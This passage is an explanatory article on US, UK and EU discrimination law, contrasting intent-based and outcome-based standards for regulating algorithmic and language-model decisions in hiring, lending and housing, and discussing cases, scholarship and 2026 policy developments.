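# Disparate treatment and disparate impact as ways to regulate AI decisions

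## The two standards and how each is proved

Discrimination law uses two standards to limit how employers, lenders, landlords and public bodies make decisions about people. A reason-based standard, called disparate treatment in the United States, forbids deciding on certain grounds, such as race or sex, whatever the results. An outcome-based standard, called disparate impact, forbids unjustified harm to a protected group, whatever the reason for the decision. Judges and legislators developed both with human decision-makers in mind, but according to the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, they apply equally when a firm uses machine learning.

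Suppose a bank decides on loans using a model that takes in each applicant's income, debts, payment history and home address. The model has no field for race, and nobody at the bank looks at race. It still refuses 45 of every 100 Black applicants and 30 of every 100 white ones.

A disparate treatment claim depends on the bank's grounds for its decision. The court would ask whether this Black applicant would have got the loan if she had been white and her file otherwise the same, whether someone chose the inputs or set the cutoff in order to keep Black borrowers out, and whether the home address is working as a proxy, an input that carries information about race and can stand in for it. If the answer to all three is no, the gap between 45 and 30 is lawful under this standard. A disparate impact claim starts from the gap. The court would ask whether the model causes it, whether the model serves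 a real need of the bank's, and whether some other model would serve that need with a smaller gap. So the bank could defeat the treatment claim and still lose on impact. Conversely, a loan officer who marks down one applicant for being Black has committed disparate treatment even if the bank approves Black and white applicants at the same rate overall.

Most of the detailed law comes from employment, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Courts have applied the same ideas in housing, credit and other fields, but how far disparate impact still reaches outside employment is now disputed.

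### Disparate treatment

The key words of Title VII are "because of". An employer may not refuse to hire anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin", according to *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute.

The leading account of those two words is in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided for workers fired for being gay or transgender. The Court read the words as a test of but-for causation, under which a trait is a cause of a decision if the decision would have been different without it. A court applies the test by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the result changes. A decision can have several but-for causes. Suppose a job applicant would have been hired with another year's experience, and would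 also have been hired had she been white. Her inexperience and her race are both but-for causes of the rejection. The employer, in the words of the decision's syllabus, "cannot avoid liability just by citing some other factor". Since 1991, Title VII has also contained an easier route, under which the plaintiff need only show that race or sex was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision.

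Changing one thing at a time is difficult. In *Bostock*, the Court imagined changing an employee's sex while keeping the sex of the people he was attracted to the same. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* criticises this sort of "attribute-flipping" as a narrow view of causation that produces brittle tests. If race helped to shape a person's school, street and work history, it is unclear what it would mean to change her race and keep all of them the same. The legal test depends on which facts are held fixed, and the word "because" doesn't specify them.

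A plaintiff may prove intentional discrimination with direct or circumstantial evidence, according to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The evidence is sometimes direct, as when an employer tells a candidate that race was the reason for its decision, but it is usually circumstantial. When it is only circumstantial, courts mostly follow the burden-shifting method that the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973).

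The plaintiff must first make a prima facie case, which means offering enough evidence for the claim to proceed. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the usual elements. The plaintiff has a protected trait, suffered an adverse decision, was qualified, and fared worse than someone without the trait. These elements are easy to meet, and they create a presumption of discrimination because such facts, if unexplained, probably mean discrimination. The employer then has to give a legitimate reason for its decision. If it does, the plaintiff must show that the reason is a pretext, not the real one. The burden of persuasion stays with her throughout. As the U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Wards Cove* (1989), she must disprove the employer's claim that it acted on a neutral consideration.

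Many plaintiffs lose at the last step, proving pretext. Under the courts' "honest belief" rule, an employer can win by showing that it sincerely believed in its reason, even if the reason was foolish or mistaken. The legal scholar Katie Eyer, whose figures the textbook chapter quotes, reports that only 4 of every 100 discrimination plaintiffs who litigate to a conclusion obtain any relief. That count excludes settlements, which probably include many of the stronger cases, so it doesn't measure how often good claims fail.

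A scoring model makes pretext harder to prove. The employer will say that the applicant's score fell below a cutoff applied to everyone, and this is likely to be true. The classic way to prove pretext is to show that a manager's explanation is false. If the explanation is true, the plaintiff can't do that, and she has to find out what produced the score.

The *McDonnell Douglas* method has critics on the Supreme Court. In *Ames* (2025), the justices held unanimously that plaintiffs from majority groups need no more evidence than other plaintiffs. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, added that the method has no basis in Title VII's text, draws an artificial line between direct and circumstantial evidence, and fits badly with cases of mixed motives. The Congressional Research Service notes that he also said the Court has never required judges to use the method at summary judgment, when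 they decide whether a case needs a trial. The Court has since declined several chances to revisit the method, including one in January 2026, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026), and another reported in May by Mealey's in *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More* (2026). Lower courts still use the method but disagree about whether they must.

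### Intent, motive and causation

Lawyers describe the disparate treatment claim in terms of causation, intent and motive. Title VII uses the causal phrase "because of", and another of its clauses refers to "intentional discrimination". In *Ames*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) described the plaintiff's opening task as showing that the employer acted with a discriminatory motive. When a biased manager turns someone down, all three are usually present and a court seldom has to choose among them, but it may have to when the decision involves AI.

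Causation is whether the trait made a difference to the result, intent is whether the decision-maker meant to decide by the trait, and motive is why they wanted to. Intent can exist without ill will, and it can exist without causation. A bank that charges Black borrowers more because its analysts think they default more often commits disparate treatment, because it intends to decide by race, even though its motive is profit and it may bear no ill will. A manager who wants no Black drivers and rejects a Black applicant without a driving licence has both the intent and a bad motive, but race is not a but-for cause of the rejection, since the applicant would have been rejected anyway for lacking a licence.

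An AI system can cause a difference in treatment that nobody intended. Suppose a model rates the same CV lower when the name at the top is one more common among Black Americans, and nobody at the firm wanted this or perhaps even knew about it. If Title VII requires only causation, and the name counts as race, this is disparate treatment. If someone must have intended the difference, the rejected applicant has no treatment claim and has to rely on disparate impact. Much of the disagreement over how to regulate AI decisions stems from this question, and the statute's wording offers some support for both readings.

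### Disparate impact

The outcome-based standard entered US law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Before the Civil Rights Act, Duke Power, an electricity company, openly kept Black employees in its labor department. The best-paid worker there earned less than the worst-paid worker in any other department, according to the case summary in Quimbee's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*. In 1955 the company began to require a high school diploma for those other departments, and on the day the Act took effect, it added aptitude tests.

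The lower courts found no intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because the diploma and test requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and neither was significantly related to job performance. The fullest recent account of the ruling is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. The office opposes broad use of *Griggs* and calls it controversial, but quotes its central reasoning fairly. The Court reasoned that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation", so good intentions could not save a practice that worked as a "built-in headwind" against one group.

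Readers of *Griggs* have drawn two rationales for disparate impact from it. Given Duke Power's history and the date of its new tests, the ruling looks like a way to detect hidden intent through its effects. But the Court also traced the gap in test scores to unequal schooling, which the company had not caused, and this suggests a broader aim of removing barriers that perpetuate past injustice. The choice of rationale matters for an AI model that was built without any intent to exclude. An innocent explanation for the gap ought to end the case if disparate impact exists to expose hidden intent, but it is irrelevant if the purpose is to remove needless barriers.

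*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) narrowed the doctrine. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, the workers on the canning lines were mostly nonwhite and those in the other jobs mostly white. A lower court had ruled that this contrast was enough to start a case. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that employers who faced liability for raw imbalance would adopt quotas. It required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice behind the gap. It also held that the employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification, while the plaintiff had to persuade the court that there was none. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII for the first time, kept the requirement of a specific practice, and made the employer prove the business justification. A case under the amended statute has three steps.

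The plaintiff must first demonstrate that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". How large the gap must be and how to measure it are both disputed. The requirement that the practice be "particular" comes from *Wards Cove*, but Congress added an exception. If the elements of a decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The drafters did not have machine learning in mind, but a model that combines hundreds of interacting inputs into one score seems likely to qualify.

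The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". This is the business necessity defence, which Title VII doesn't define. In 1976 the Supreme Court said that a rational basis was not enough and that the employer had to validate its practice against job performance. One accepted method was to check whether test scores correlate with later results, which is much like checking whether a model predicts what it is supposed to. The Office of Legal Counsel now maintains that a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. That position is hard to reconcile with the 1976 description, and the office supports it mainly by arguing that a stricter test would raise constitutional problems.

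If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves the same need with a smaller gap and that the employer refuses to adopt. For the bank, this might be a second model that predicts default equally well but refuses fewer Black applicants. Plaintiffs have found this step hard because, as outsiders, they don't know how the business works. Congress left the details to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*.

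### The constitutional rule

*Griggs* interprets a statute. The Constitution, which binds government bodies but not private firms, is narrower, as the U.S. Supreme Court settled in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Applicants to the Washington, D.C. police force had to score at least 40 out of 80 on a verbal ability test called Test 21. Black applicants failed it at four times the rate of white applicants. An appeals court applied the *Griggs* standard and held that, without proof that the test measured job performance, this gap violated the Constitution.

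The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a law or official act that is neutral on its face violates equal protection only if it has a discriminatory purpose. The justices reasoned that a rule against unequal effects could put in doubt "a whole range of tax, welfare, public service, regulatory, and licensing statutes" that burden the poor, and therefore the average Black citizen, more heavily. They said legislatures should decide whether to extend such a rule beyond the fields that already had one.

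Unequal outcomes can still help prove discriminatory purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Davis* that judges may often infer purpose from all the facts together, including a heavier effect on one race, and that some patterns, such as the total exclusion of Black citizens from juries, are very hard to explain without it. The facts about Test 21 did not support an inference of discriminatory purpose. The police department had actively sought Black recruits, who made up 44% of its intake since 1969, and a study linked test scores to success in the training course. So a city that uses a scoring model to allocate inspections or benefits does not violate equal protection merely because the model's errors fall more on one group. A plaintiff would need evidence of discriminatory purpose, or a statute that goes further than the Constitution.

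### Direct and indirect discrimination

The EU and the UK have a similar pair of rules. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) sets out the UK version, which is broadly the same as the EU's because the two developed together while the UK was a member. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the decision-maker cannot justify it as a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. The claimant doesn't have to explain why the practice has that effect.

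Sargeant and Magnusson warn against treating direct discrimination as a translation of disparate treatment, because direct discrimination needs no intent. The test is whether the characteristic is the reason for the treatment, and a criterion that matches the characteristic exactly, as pregnancy matches female sex, counts as the characteristic itself. The CV model that marks down certain names could therefore fall under direct discrimination in London even if nobody intended it to do so.

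Direct discrimination is also very hard to justify, except when it is based on age. There are narrow allowances, such as for a job that really requires a person of one sex, but otherwise a good business reason is no defence. Accurate statistics don't help either. Insurers in the EU used to set premiums partly by sex, using sound actuarial data, until the European Court of Justice ended the practice from 2012. Indirect discrimination, by contrast, is always open to justification. US law is similar in that Title VII bars business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination. But a European employer can commit direct discrimination without intending to, and then has almost no defence.

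### How the deciding systems are built

A court can find out different things about a decision depending on what made it. In the bank example, developers collect past borrowers' files, which contain the facts known at the time of application, *x*, and the outcome of interest, *y*, in this case whether the borrower defaulted. Training searches for a formula that turns *x* into an estimated probability of *y* and fits the past cases as closely as possible. The bank then sets a threshold and lends to applicants whose estimated risk is at or below it. People choose the inputs, the outcome and the threshold, but the weight of each input is derived from the data.

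The choice of which outcome to predict can do more harm than any of the inputs. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer and so live further from work on average, this definition counts against them even when they do the job better.

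The labels on past cases can also cause trouble. In the 1980s a British medical school with too many applicants built a program to sort them, based on admission files from earlier years. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who selected students in those years had done so. The bank's model, by contrast, predicts default, which is an event, so it can at least be right or wrong about the world. A model that predicts whom earlier staff would have admitted reproduces their biases along with their judgment, even if it predicts their decisions perfectly.

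A large language model that screens CVs is made differently. Its developer, the firm that builds the system, trains it to predict text from a very large body of writing, and then to follow instructions and give useful answers. The deployer, the firm that uses it to decide about people, may supply no past decisions. It gives the model a job description, a CV and an instruction to rate the candidate from 1 to 10, and the model writes a rating. The deployer has not picked an outcome for the model to predict, such as default, and there is no fixed list of inputs to inspect. The model processes the whole CV, including the applicant's name, schools, clubs and career breaks, so leaving out a field for race achieves little. The rating can change when the instruction changes slightly, and sometimes when the same CV is run twice.

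Unlike a scoring formula, a language model can also give reasons in plain words. Many models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. If the written reasons are the ones that affected the rating, the chain of thought seems to be evidence that a disparate treatment plaintiff rarely gets from a human manager.

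## The case for judging AI by its outcomes

A model can shut a group out of jobs, loans or homes even though nobody who built or used it meant to do so. The main argument for judging AI by its outcomes is that a rule based on intent will miss this harm.

### How a model disadvantages a group without intent

The best-known account of how this happens is Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), published in final form in the *California Law Review* in 2016. Solon Barocas, a researcher on machine learning and fairness, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer, also gave the EEOC a plainer version, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). They went through the places where a model that finds patterns in the records of past employees can go wrong.

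The problem can start with the choice of what an algorithm predicts, because each measure of a "good" employee favours somewhat different people. Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer who worked in the Biden White House, gives a medical example in a January 2026 report for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American advocacy groups. A health care algorithm that affected millions of patients used past spending to estimate medical need. The health system had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm consistently underestimated what they needed.

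The labels on past cases can carry old prejudice, as they did at the British medical school. Barocas and Selbst point out that a model will mark down details such as a degree from a women's college or a historically Black college if the employer always did. They add that people may really perform worse in a workplace that is hostile to them. The firm's records are then accurate, but a model built on them still passes the harm on to the next applicants.

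Unrepresentative data cause a different kind of error. If a firm has employed few older people, its records contain few examples of older people who did the job well. Those few may have had different credentials from the successful younger staff. A model trained on these records will score applicants mostly on the credentials of the younger majority, so a capable older applicant who lacks them will get a low score.

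Coarse features do similar damage. The reputation of an applicant's university is a weak indicator of her skills, but the employer can look it up for free. Members of some groups attend prestigious universities less often, so an employer whose model relies on reputation will overlook more of the able people in those groups. The employer could assess them more accurately with better information, but would have to pay for it.

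All of these are errors, at least in principle, but a model can also exclude people because it is accurate. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It stopped using distance because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how closely a factor must track race before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be before an employer may use it anyway.

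An employer could choose such a factor on purpose to hide a wish to exclude. Barocas and Selbst thought this the lesser danger, because intentional discrimination was already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gained little from an expensive way of hiding it. Hiding it this way is cheaper now than it was in 2015, but an unprejudiced employer can still cause any of the problems above by accident.

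### Why a model may be easier to challenge than a manager

In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026), law professors Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler argue that disparate impact law works better against algorithms than against the human decision-makers it was designed for. Many other legal scholars have concluded that it works poorly for AI and that legislators need to write something new. Kim and Eisler attribute the advantage to three properties of algorithms, which they call consistency, replicability and flatness.

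They use "consistency" to mean that an algorithm applies the same criteria, with the same weights, to everyone. A hiring manager may judge two identical CVs differently because of the time of day, the order of the pile or her mood. Even with thousands of such judgments, it is hard to show that one practice, rather than many individual quirks, produced the gap between groups. A plaintiff's expert can run an algorithm on a set of applicants, compare the selection rates and test whether the difference is statistically significant. This helps the plaintiff establish that a gap exists, which is the first thing a plaintiff must do.

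Replicability means an expert can rerun the model on the same files or on altered ones. Kim and Eisler think this helps plaintiffs with the rest of the claim, starting with the requirement to identify a particular practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue the retailer together, largely because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion. That ruling concerned class actions, and the Court accepted that leaving decisions to managers can count as a practice, so the case illustrates the difficulty of meeting the requirement more than it prevents such claims. A single model that scores every applicant avoids this difficulty. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court has described one company's screening software as a "unified policy".

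An employer with a scoring model would also have to give a more specific defence, explaining why the model's inputs, weights and cutoff are necessary for the job. A manager can appeal to "holistic judgment", which is vague and hard to rebut. If the plaintiff then has to propose a less discriminatory alternative, she can suggest dropping an input or retraining the model on better data, and an expert can measure the result, which isn't possible with a manager's judgment.

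Kim and Eisler answer the complaint that AI is a black box by arguing that a model is flat, meaning that it is one uniform process with no competing motives to disentangle. A manager's decision mixes stated criteria with implicit bias, office culture and personal feeling, and any of these might have caused a gap in outcomes between groups. Human minds are also opaque, and courts developed disparate impact for decisions whose inner workings they couldn't observe. The plaintiff has to show that a practice produces a gap, but not how it does so.

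Kim and Eisler's claim about motives is the weakest part of their argument. They support it with a general description of how large networks compute, which doesn't settle the matter, and a network trained on the writing of millions of people may well combine many conflicting tendencies. But their answer to the black box complaint doesn't depend on this claim, because an expert can measure a gap from a system's inputs and outputs, however complicated the process between them is.

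### Models that sample and models that change

Consistency is harder to defend for language models. Kim and Eisler call the outputs of algorithms "deterministic", but elsewhere they accept that the same input can produce different outputs. The second description fits most language models as firms run them. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one partly at random, so the same CV may get a 7 on one run and a 6 on the next.

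Kim and Eisler reply that the random draws come from a fixed distribution, so patterns across many applicants remain stable. They cite a study in which researchers had prominent language models rate about 361,000 CVs and found consistent disparities by race and sex.

Randomness in a model's decisions makes a group disparity harder to prove, but an expert can overcome this by running the model many times. Suppose a model passes a CV 60% of the time with one name and 55% of the time with another. If the expert runs each version 100 times, the standard error of the measured gap is √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 7 percentage points. That is larger than the true gap of 5 points, so the test would probably miss it. With 10,000 runs of each version, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the gap is clear. Such a test would be impractical with a human manager. Randomness is a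 greater problem for an individual who wants to know why she received a particular score.

Updates are more damaging to the argument. Kim and Eisler describe a model whose weights stay fixed after training, and they don't discuss what happens when the developer replaces it, as developers do. A deployer can also rewrite its instructions to the model at any time. If an applicant is turned down in March and their lawyers get access to the system a year later, the lawyers may be testing a different system. They can then replicate the decision only if somebody kept the old model, its instructions and its cutoff.

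The firm's record of past decisions, if it kept one, would still show a gap. But the record may cover several versions of the system, and the employer could argue that each version was a separate practice with too few applicants to prove anything. The plaintiff might cite Title VII's exception for processes whose parts cannot be separated for analysis. Congress wrote that exception for the elements of a single process, and it isn't clear that a court would extend it to successive versions.

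Human involvement weakens the contrast further. Many employers use a score to help a recruiter decide, and some use one tool to read CVs and another to rank applicants. The final gap between groups then reflects the recruiter's habits as well as the software. Kim and Eisler's case is strongest when one stable model decides alone, or when a plaintiff can examine a screening stage separately.

### When a correlation serves as the justification

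Even if the plaintiff proves a disparity, the employer can win by showing business necessity, and some scholars who sympathise with disparate impact expect the doctrine to fail at this step. Barocas and Selbst called it the best hope for people whom data mining harms, but concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless" the use of data mining. Data mining is designed to make predictions, and courts and the EEOC, in its guidelines, accepted hiring practices that predicted job performance.

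Pauline Kim developed the objection most fully in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017). Disparate impact law grew up around written employment tests. The makers of those tests began with a theory about which abilities a job required, and a court could check whether the test measured them. Data mining software searches records for whatever correlates with good performance, without starting from a theory, and the employer uses what it finds. Kim calls it "tautological" to ask whether such a model is "job related" in the sense of being correlated with performance, because any competently built model would pass.

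Pauline Kim cites a finding that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed in their jobs longer than those who used the one already on the computer. The choice of browser might reflect some useful trait, or the pattern might be a coincidence. An employer that screened applicants by browser could show the correlation in court without knowing which explanation was right. Judges often defer to employers about what a job requires, but Kim sees no reason to defer when the employer never formed a view on the question.

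Biased labels make the problem worse. As Barocas and Selbst explained to the EEOC, a model trained on prejudiced performance reviews will do well on the usual validity checks, because the data used for checking contain the same prejudice. An employer that bought its model from a vendor may also be unable to fix it, so a plaintiff will struggle to show that the employer "refused" a better alternative.

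Pauline Kim's remedy keeps the focus on outcomes. She would require the employer to prove that its model is both statistically valid and "substantively meaningful", so an unexplained correlation would not be enough. Plaintiffs could establish a gap between groups from the model's results on its own training data. Developers would have to keep data on race and sex, because nobody can test for a gap without them. In return, employers could defend a biased screening step by showing that the selection process as a whole is not biased, a defence the Supreme Court rejected by five votes to four in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982).

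Kim and Eisler cite her article as an example of the view they reject. They answer that a company must defend the specific model it used, and that a company which can't interpret its own model will struggle to show that the model is job related. This assumes that judges will ask for an explanation. If judges accept a correlation, as Barocas and Selbst feared, the company can introduce a validation study and leave the model unexplained. Kim and Eisler's answer works well under Pauline Kim's proposed rule, but rather poorly under the lenient reading of business necessity that the Office of Legal Counsel now favours.

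Employers' use of language models probably helps plaintiffs in this dispute. The tautology arises because the developer fitted the model to records of job performance. An employer that asks a general-purpose language model to rate CVs from 1 to 10 has not fitted it to any such records, and may have no evidence that candidates rated 8 do better work than those rated 5. It would have to collect that evidence, much as employers once had to validate written tests.

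### Why few claims have succeeded

Although the law seems well suited to algorithms, Kim and Eisler concede that there has been no wave of successful cases, which they attribute mainly to a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and those who suspect it can't tell which of several tools in a chain led to their rejection. Each applicant also sees only her own result, while a disparate impact claim needs the results for whole groups. Kim and Eisler treat other obstacles, such as trade secrets and uncertainty over whether vendors are liable, as secondary.

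The shortage of cases fits this explanation, but it would also fit Pauline Kim's. When few plaintiffs get as far as the employer's defence, courts rarely have to decide whether a correlation alone satisfies it. Better information might lead to many more lawsuits that employers then win.

Kim and Eisler propose three reforms to expose gaps so that existing law can address them. The first would extend the civil rights practice of using testers, people who apply for a flat or a job only to see how the landlord or employer treats them. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a tester who had received false information about vacancies to sue under the Fair Housing Act, even though she never meant to rent. Testers of an algorithm would submit applications from invented people. A federal court held in 2020 that researchers who do this do not break the main US computer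 crime law merely by violating a website's terms of service.

Testing with invented applicants reveals some kinds of discrimination better than others. Testers can submit two files that differ only in the name to see whether the system reacts to it. This test can't detect a gap that comes from commuting distance, because both files give the same address. To detect that gap, testers would need a large set of profiles that resemble the real applicants, and outsiders seldom know what the real applicants are like.

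Outcome reporting would fill that gap. Larger US employers already send the government a form, the EEO-1, that breaks down their workforce by race, ethnicity and sex, but it doesn't cover the applicants they rejected. Kim and Eisler would require employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report their decisions by group as well.

The last proposal would give regulators the right to audit a system's aggregate results while leaving its source code private. Existing rules come close to this. California requires businesses to assess the risks of some automated systems, but to file only summaries with the state's privacy agency. The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it, but not to report results regularly afterwards.

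Both reporting and audits need a willing government. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as they could, so for now these proposals have better prospects in the states. Private groups can send testers without waiting for the government to act.

### What liability does outside the courtroom

Civil rights groups value disparate impact partly because it affects firms that nobody sues. Bains argues that the threat of liability gives developers a reason to test a model before they release it and to look for a fairer version that works as well, which they may never do otherwise. Critics fear that firms will respond by adjusting results to produce equal numbers, and Kim and Eisler acknowledge that repairing a model may require considering race in ways the Constitution restricts.

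His clearest example is *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher and a 16-year record of paying her rent, failed a tenant screening that relied on SafeRent's software. Housing authorities pay about 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. The software didn't count these payments, so it underestimated how much money voucher holders had for rent. Black and Hispanic tenants hold a disproportionate share of vouchers. According to Bains, the software could disadvantage them without anyone disliking them, and correcting the error would have given landlords a better estimate of who could pay.

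Bains adds that disparate impact claims can expose intentional discrimination. A plaintiff who alleges unequal effects can demand internal documents once her case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. She may learn that the model used race or sex directly, and then bring a disparate treatment claim she would not otherwise have known she had.

Pauline Kim warned, however, that strict liability might discourage employers from finding out whether their tools have unequal effects, or from using algorithms at all, even where an algorithm would be less biased than the managers it replaced. A firm that tests its tool and finds a gap has created evidence against itself. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, because a firm could no longer protect itself by not testing.

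Bains believes that fairer models are often good for business because they help firms find qualified workers and reliable borrowers. Barocas and Selbst agreed up to a point. A firm gains by correcting a faulty model that overlooks good people, but it may lose by giving up an accurate predictor such as commuting distance, so it has little reason to do that without legal pressure. But an accurate predictor is also the easiest to defend as a business necessity, and a plaintiff who challenges one will probably have to win by finding a less discriminatory alternative.

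## The case for judging AI by intent

Suppose an employer, worried about turnover, rejects applicants with long commutes. If it applies the same limit to everyone and doesn't care what race they are, many people would say it hasn't discriminated against anyone. On this view, the law should forbid decisions based on race or another protected trait, but not decisions that merely produce unequal results.

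### Why only the ground should matter

Supporters of an intent rule read Title VII's words "because of such individual's race" to mean that an employer discriminates when it treats a person worse than it would have if she were of another race. Suppose a model rejects two women, one Black and one white, because both live 30 miles away. The firm has treated them the same. A larger share of Black applicants may live that far away, but that doesn't change how the firm treated either woman. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes a 1979 Supreme Court case saying that the Constitution guarantees "equal laws, not equal results", and maintains that Title VII does the same.

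This view is coherent as an account of what ought to be unlawful, but it fits the statute less well. Another clause of the 1964 Act covers practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. EEO Leaders, a group that includes the former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, relies on those words in a July 2026 rebuttal, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarised in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Dan Morenoff (2026), in *Title VII's Classification Bar*, objects that *Griggs* cited only this clause, in a footnote and without explanation. But the Office of Legal Counsel itself accepts that Congress acquiesced in *Griggs* when it amended Title VII in 1991.

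A more practical argument is that nearly every useful criterion affects groups unequally. In *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020), the law professor Gail Heriot argues that it is hard to think of a real job qualification that doesn't disadvantage some group. Title VII covers religion and national origin as well as race and sex, so there are many groups to compare. A requirement to lift heavy boxes excludes more women, and a requirement to work on Saturdays excludes more observant Jews. A model with hundreds of inputs will almost certainly produce a gap for some group. If a gap is enough to make an employer justify its criteria, then almost any employer can be made to do so, and which ones end up in court depends on who chooses to sue.

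Critics answer that a gap only obliges the employer to explain why a policy that screens out a group is necessary, not to hire more people from that group (Ohio Employer Law Blog, 2026). The National Women's Law Center (2026), in a primer criticising the Office of Legal Counsel's position, adds that a pointless credit check shuts out capable people of every race, so removing it helps them all. These are fair replies, but they don't fully answer Heriot, whose title includes the word "presumptively" before "illegal". She objects to employers having to justify almost everything, and how serious that problem is depends on how burdensome it is to justify a policy.

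The remaining argument is about fair warning. Wencong Fa (2014), in *How would you avoid disparate impact liability?*, imagines an employer that gives 100 applicants the same test, which everyone agrees is fair, and hires the top 20. The government then tells the employer that one group passed at less than 80% of the rate of the highest-scoring group. The employer could have known from the start that it must not choose people by race, but it could not have known about this gap before it saw the scores.

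This argument is weaker for software, because a firm can run a hiring model on last year's applicants before using it on anyone, which Fa's employer couldn't do with a new test. A firm also can't be sure in advance that a language model will ignore the name at the top of a CV, so if the law forbids a race-based difference that nobody intended, the firm has to test for that too. The firm has full warning only if the law requires intent, because it can know what its own people mean to do.

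### The opinion of June 2026

The fullest official statement of the case for intent is the opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel issued on June 9, 2026. Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC, had asked whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional as her agency interprets them, and the office answered that they are not. The opinion doesn't mention AI, but its reasoning applies to hiring software as much as to written tests.

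The argument starts from the constitutional rule of *Washington v. Davis*, which forbids purposeful discrimination but not unequal effects. The office adds that the government may not pressure private employers into discrimination that it couldn't commit itself. It contends that liability for effects alone creates this pressure, because employers who fear a lawsuit will make decisions by race, as it thinks New Haven did in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The office then applies the standard principle that when one reading of a statute raises serious constitutional doubts, lawyers should prefer another reading that the words allow. Under the reading it prefers, disparate impact is only evidence of intent, and an employer is liable for a gap between groups when the gap and the surrounding facts show a significant likelihood that it meant to discriminate.

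This adopts one of the two rationales for *Griggs*, exposing hidden intent, and drops the other, removing needless barriers. The office cites Duke Power's history of segregation and the *Griggs* Court's allusion to Aesop's fable about an offer of milk to a stork and a fox. It remarks that whoever offered the milk knew one animal couldn't drink it and wanted that result. But Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

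The new reading has rather thin legal authority behind it. The idea that disparate impact might "smoke out" intent comes from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, as EEO Leaders stresses. The phrase "evidentiary device" comes from a 2003 article by the law professor Richard Primus, who concluded that disparate impact standards like Title VII's "are not now unconstitutional".

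### The voting case behind it

The office has a much stronger authority in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting rights case the Supreme Court had decided six weeks earlier. About a third of Louisianans are Black, but after the 2020 census only one of the state's six congressional districts had a Black majority. A federal judge held that the map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress amended in 1982 to cover practices that result in less opportunity for a racial group. The state drew a second majority-Black district, and opponents challenged it as a racial gerrymander. The Supreme Court agreed, six to three, holding that section 2 had never required the second district.

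To reach that result, the Court reinterpreted section 2. A state now violates it only when the circumstances support a "strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred", although a judge doesn't have to find that anyone intended to discriminate. The Court gave the example of a state whose mapping software produces many maps with majority-minority districts. If the state rejects them all and can't give a legitimate reason, a court may infer a racial motive. Plaintiffs who offer an alternative map must show that it serves all the state's lawful goals, including partisan ones, "just as well".

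In dissent, Justice Kagan accused the majority of turning a test of effects into a test of purpose. She imagined a state that splits a compact, 90% Black district among six mostly white ones. If the state says it wanted six safe Republican seats, no alternative map can both keep the old district and meet that goal, so the claim fails.

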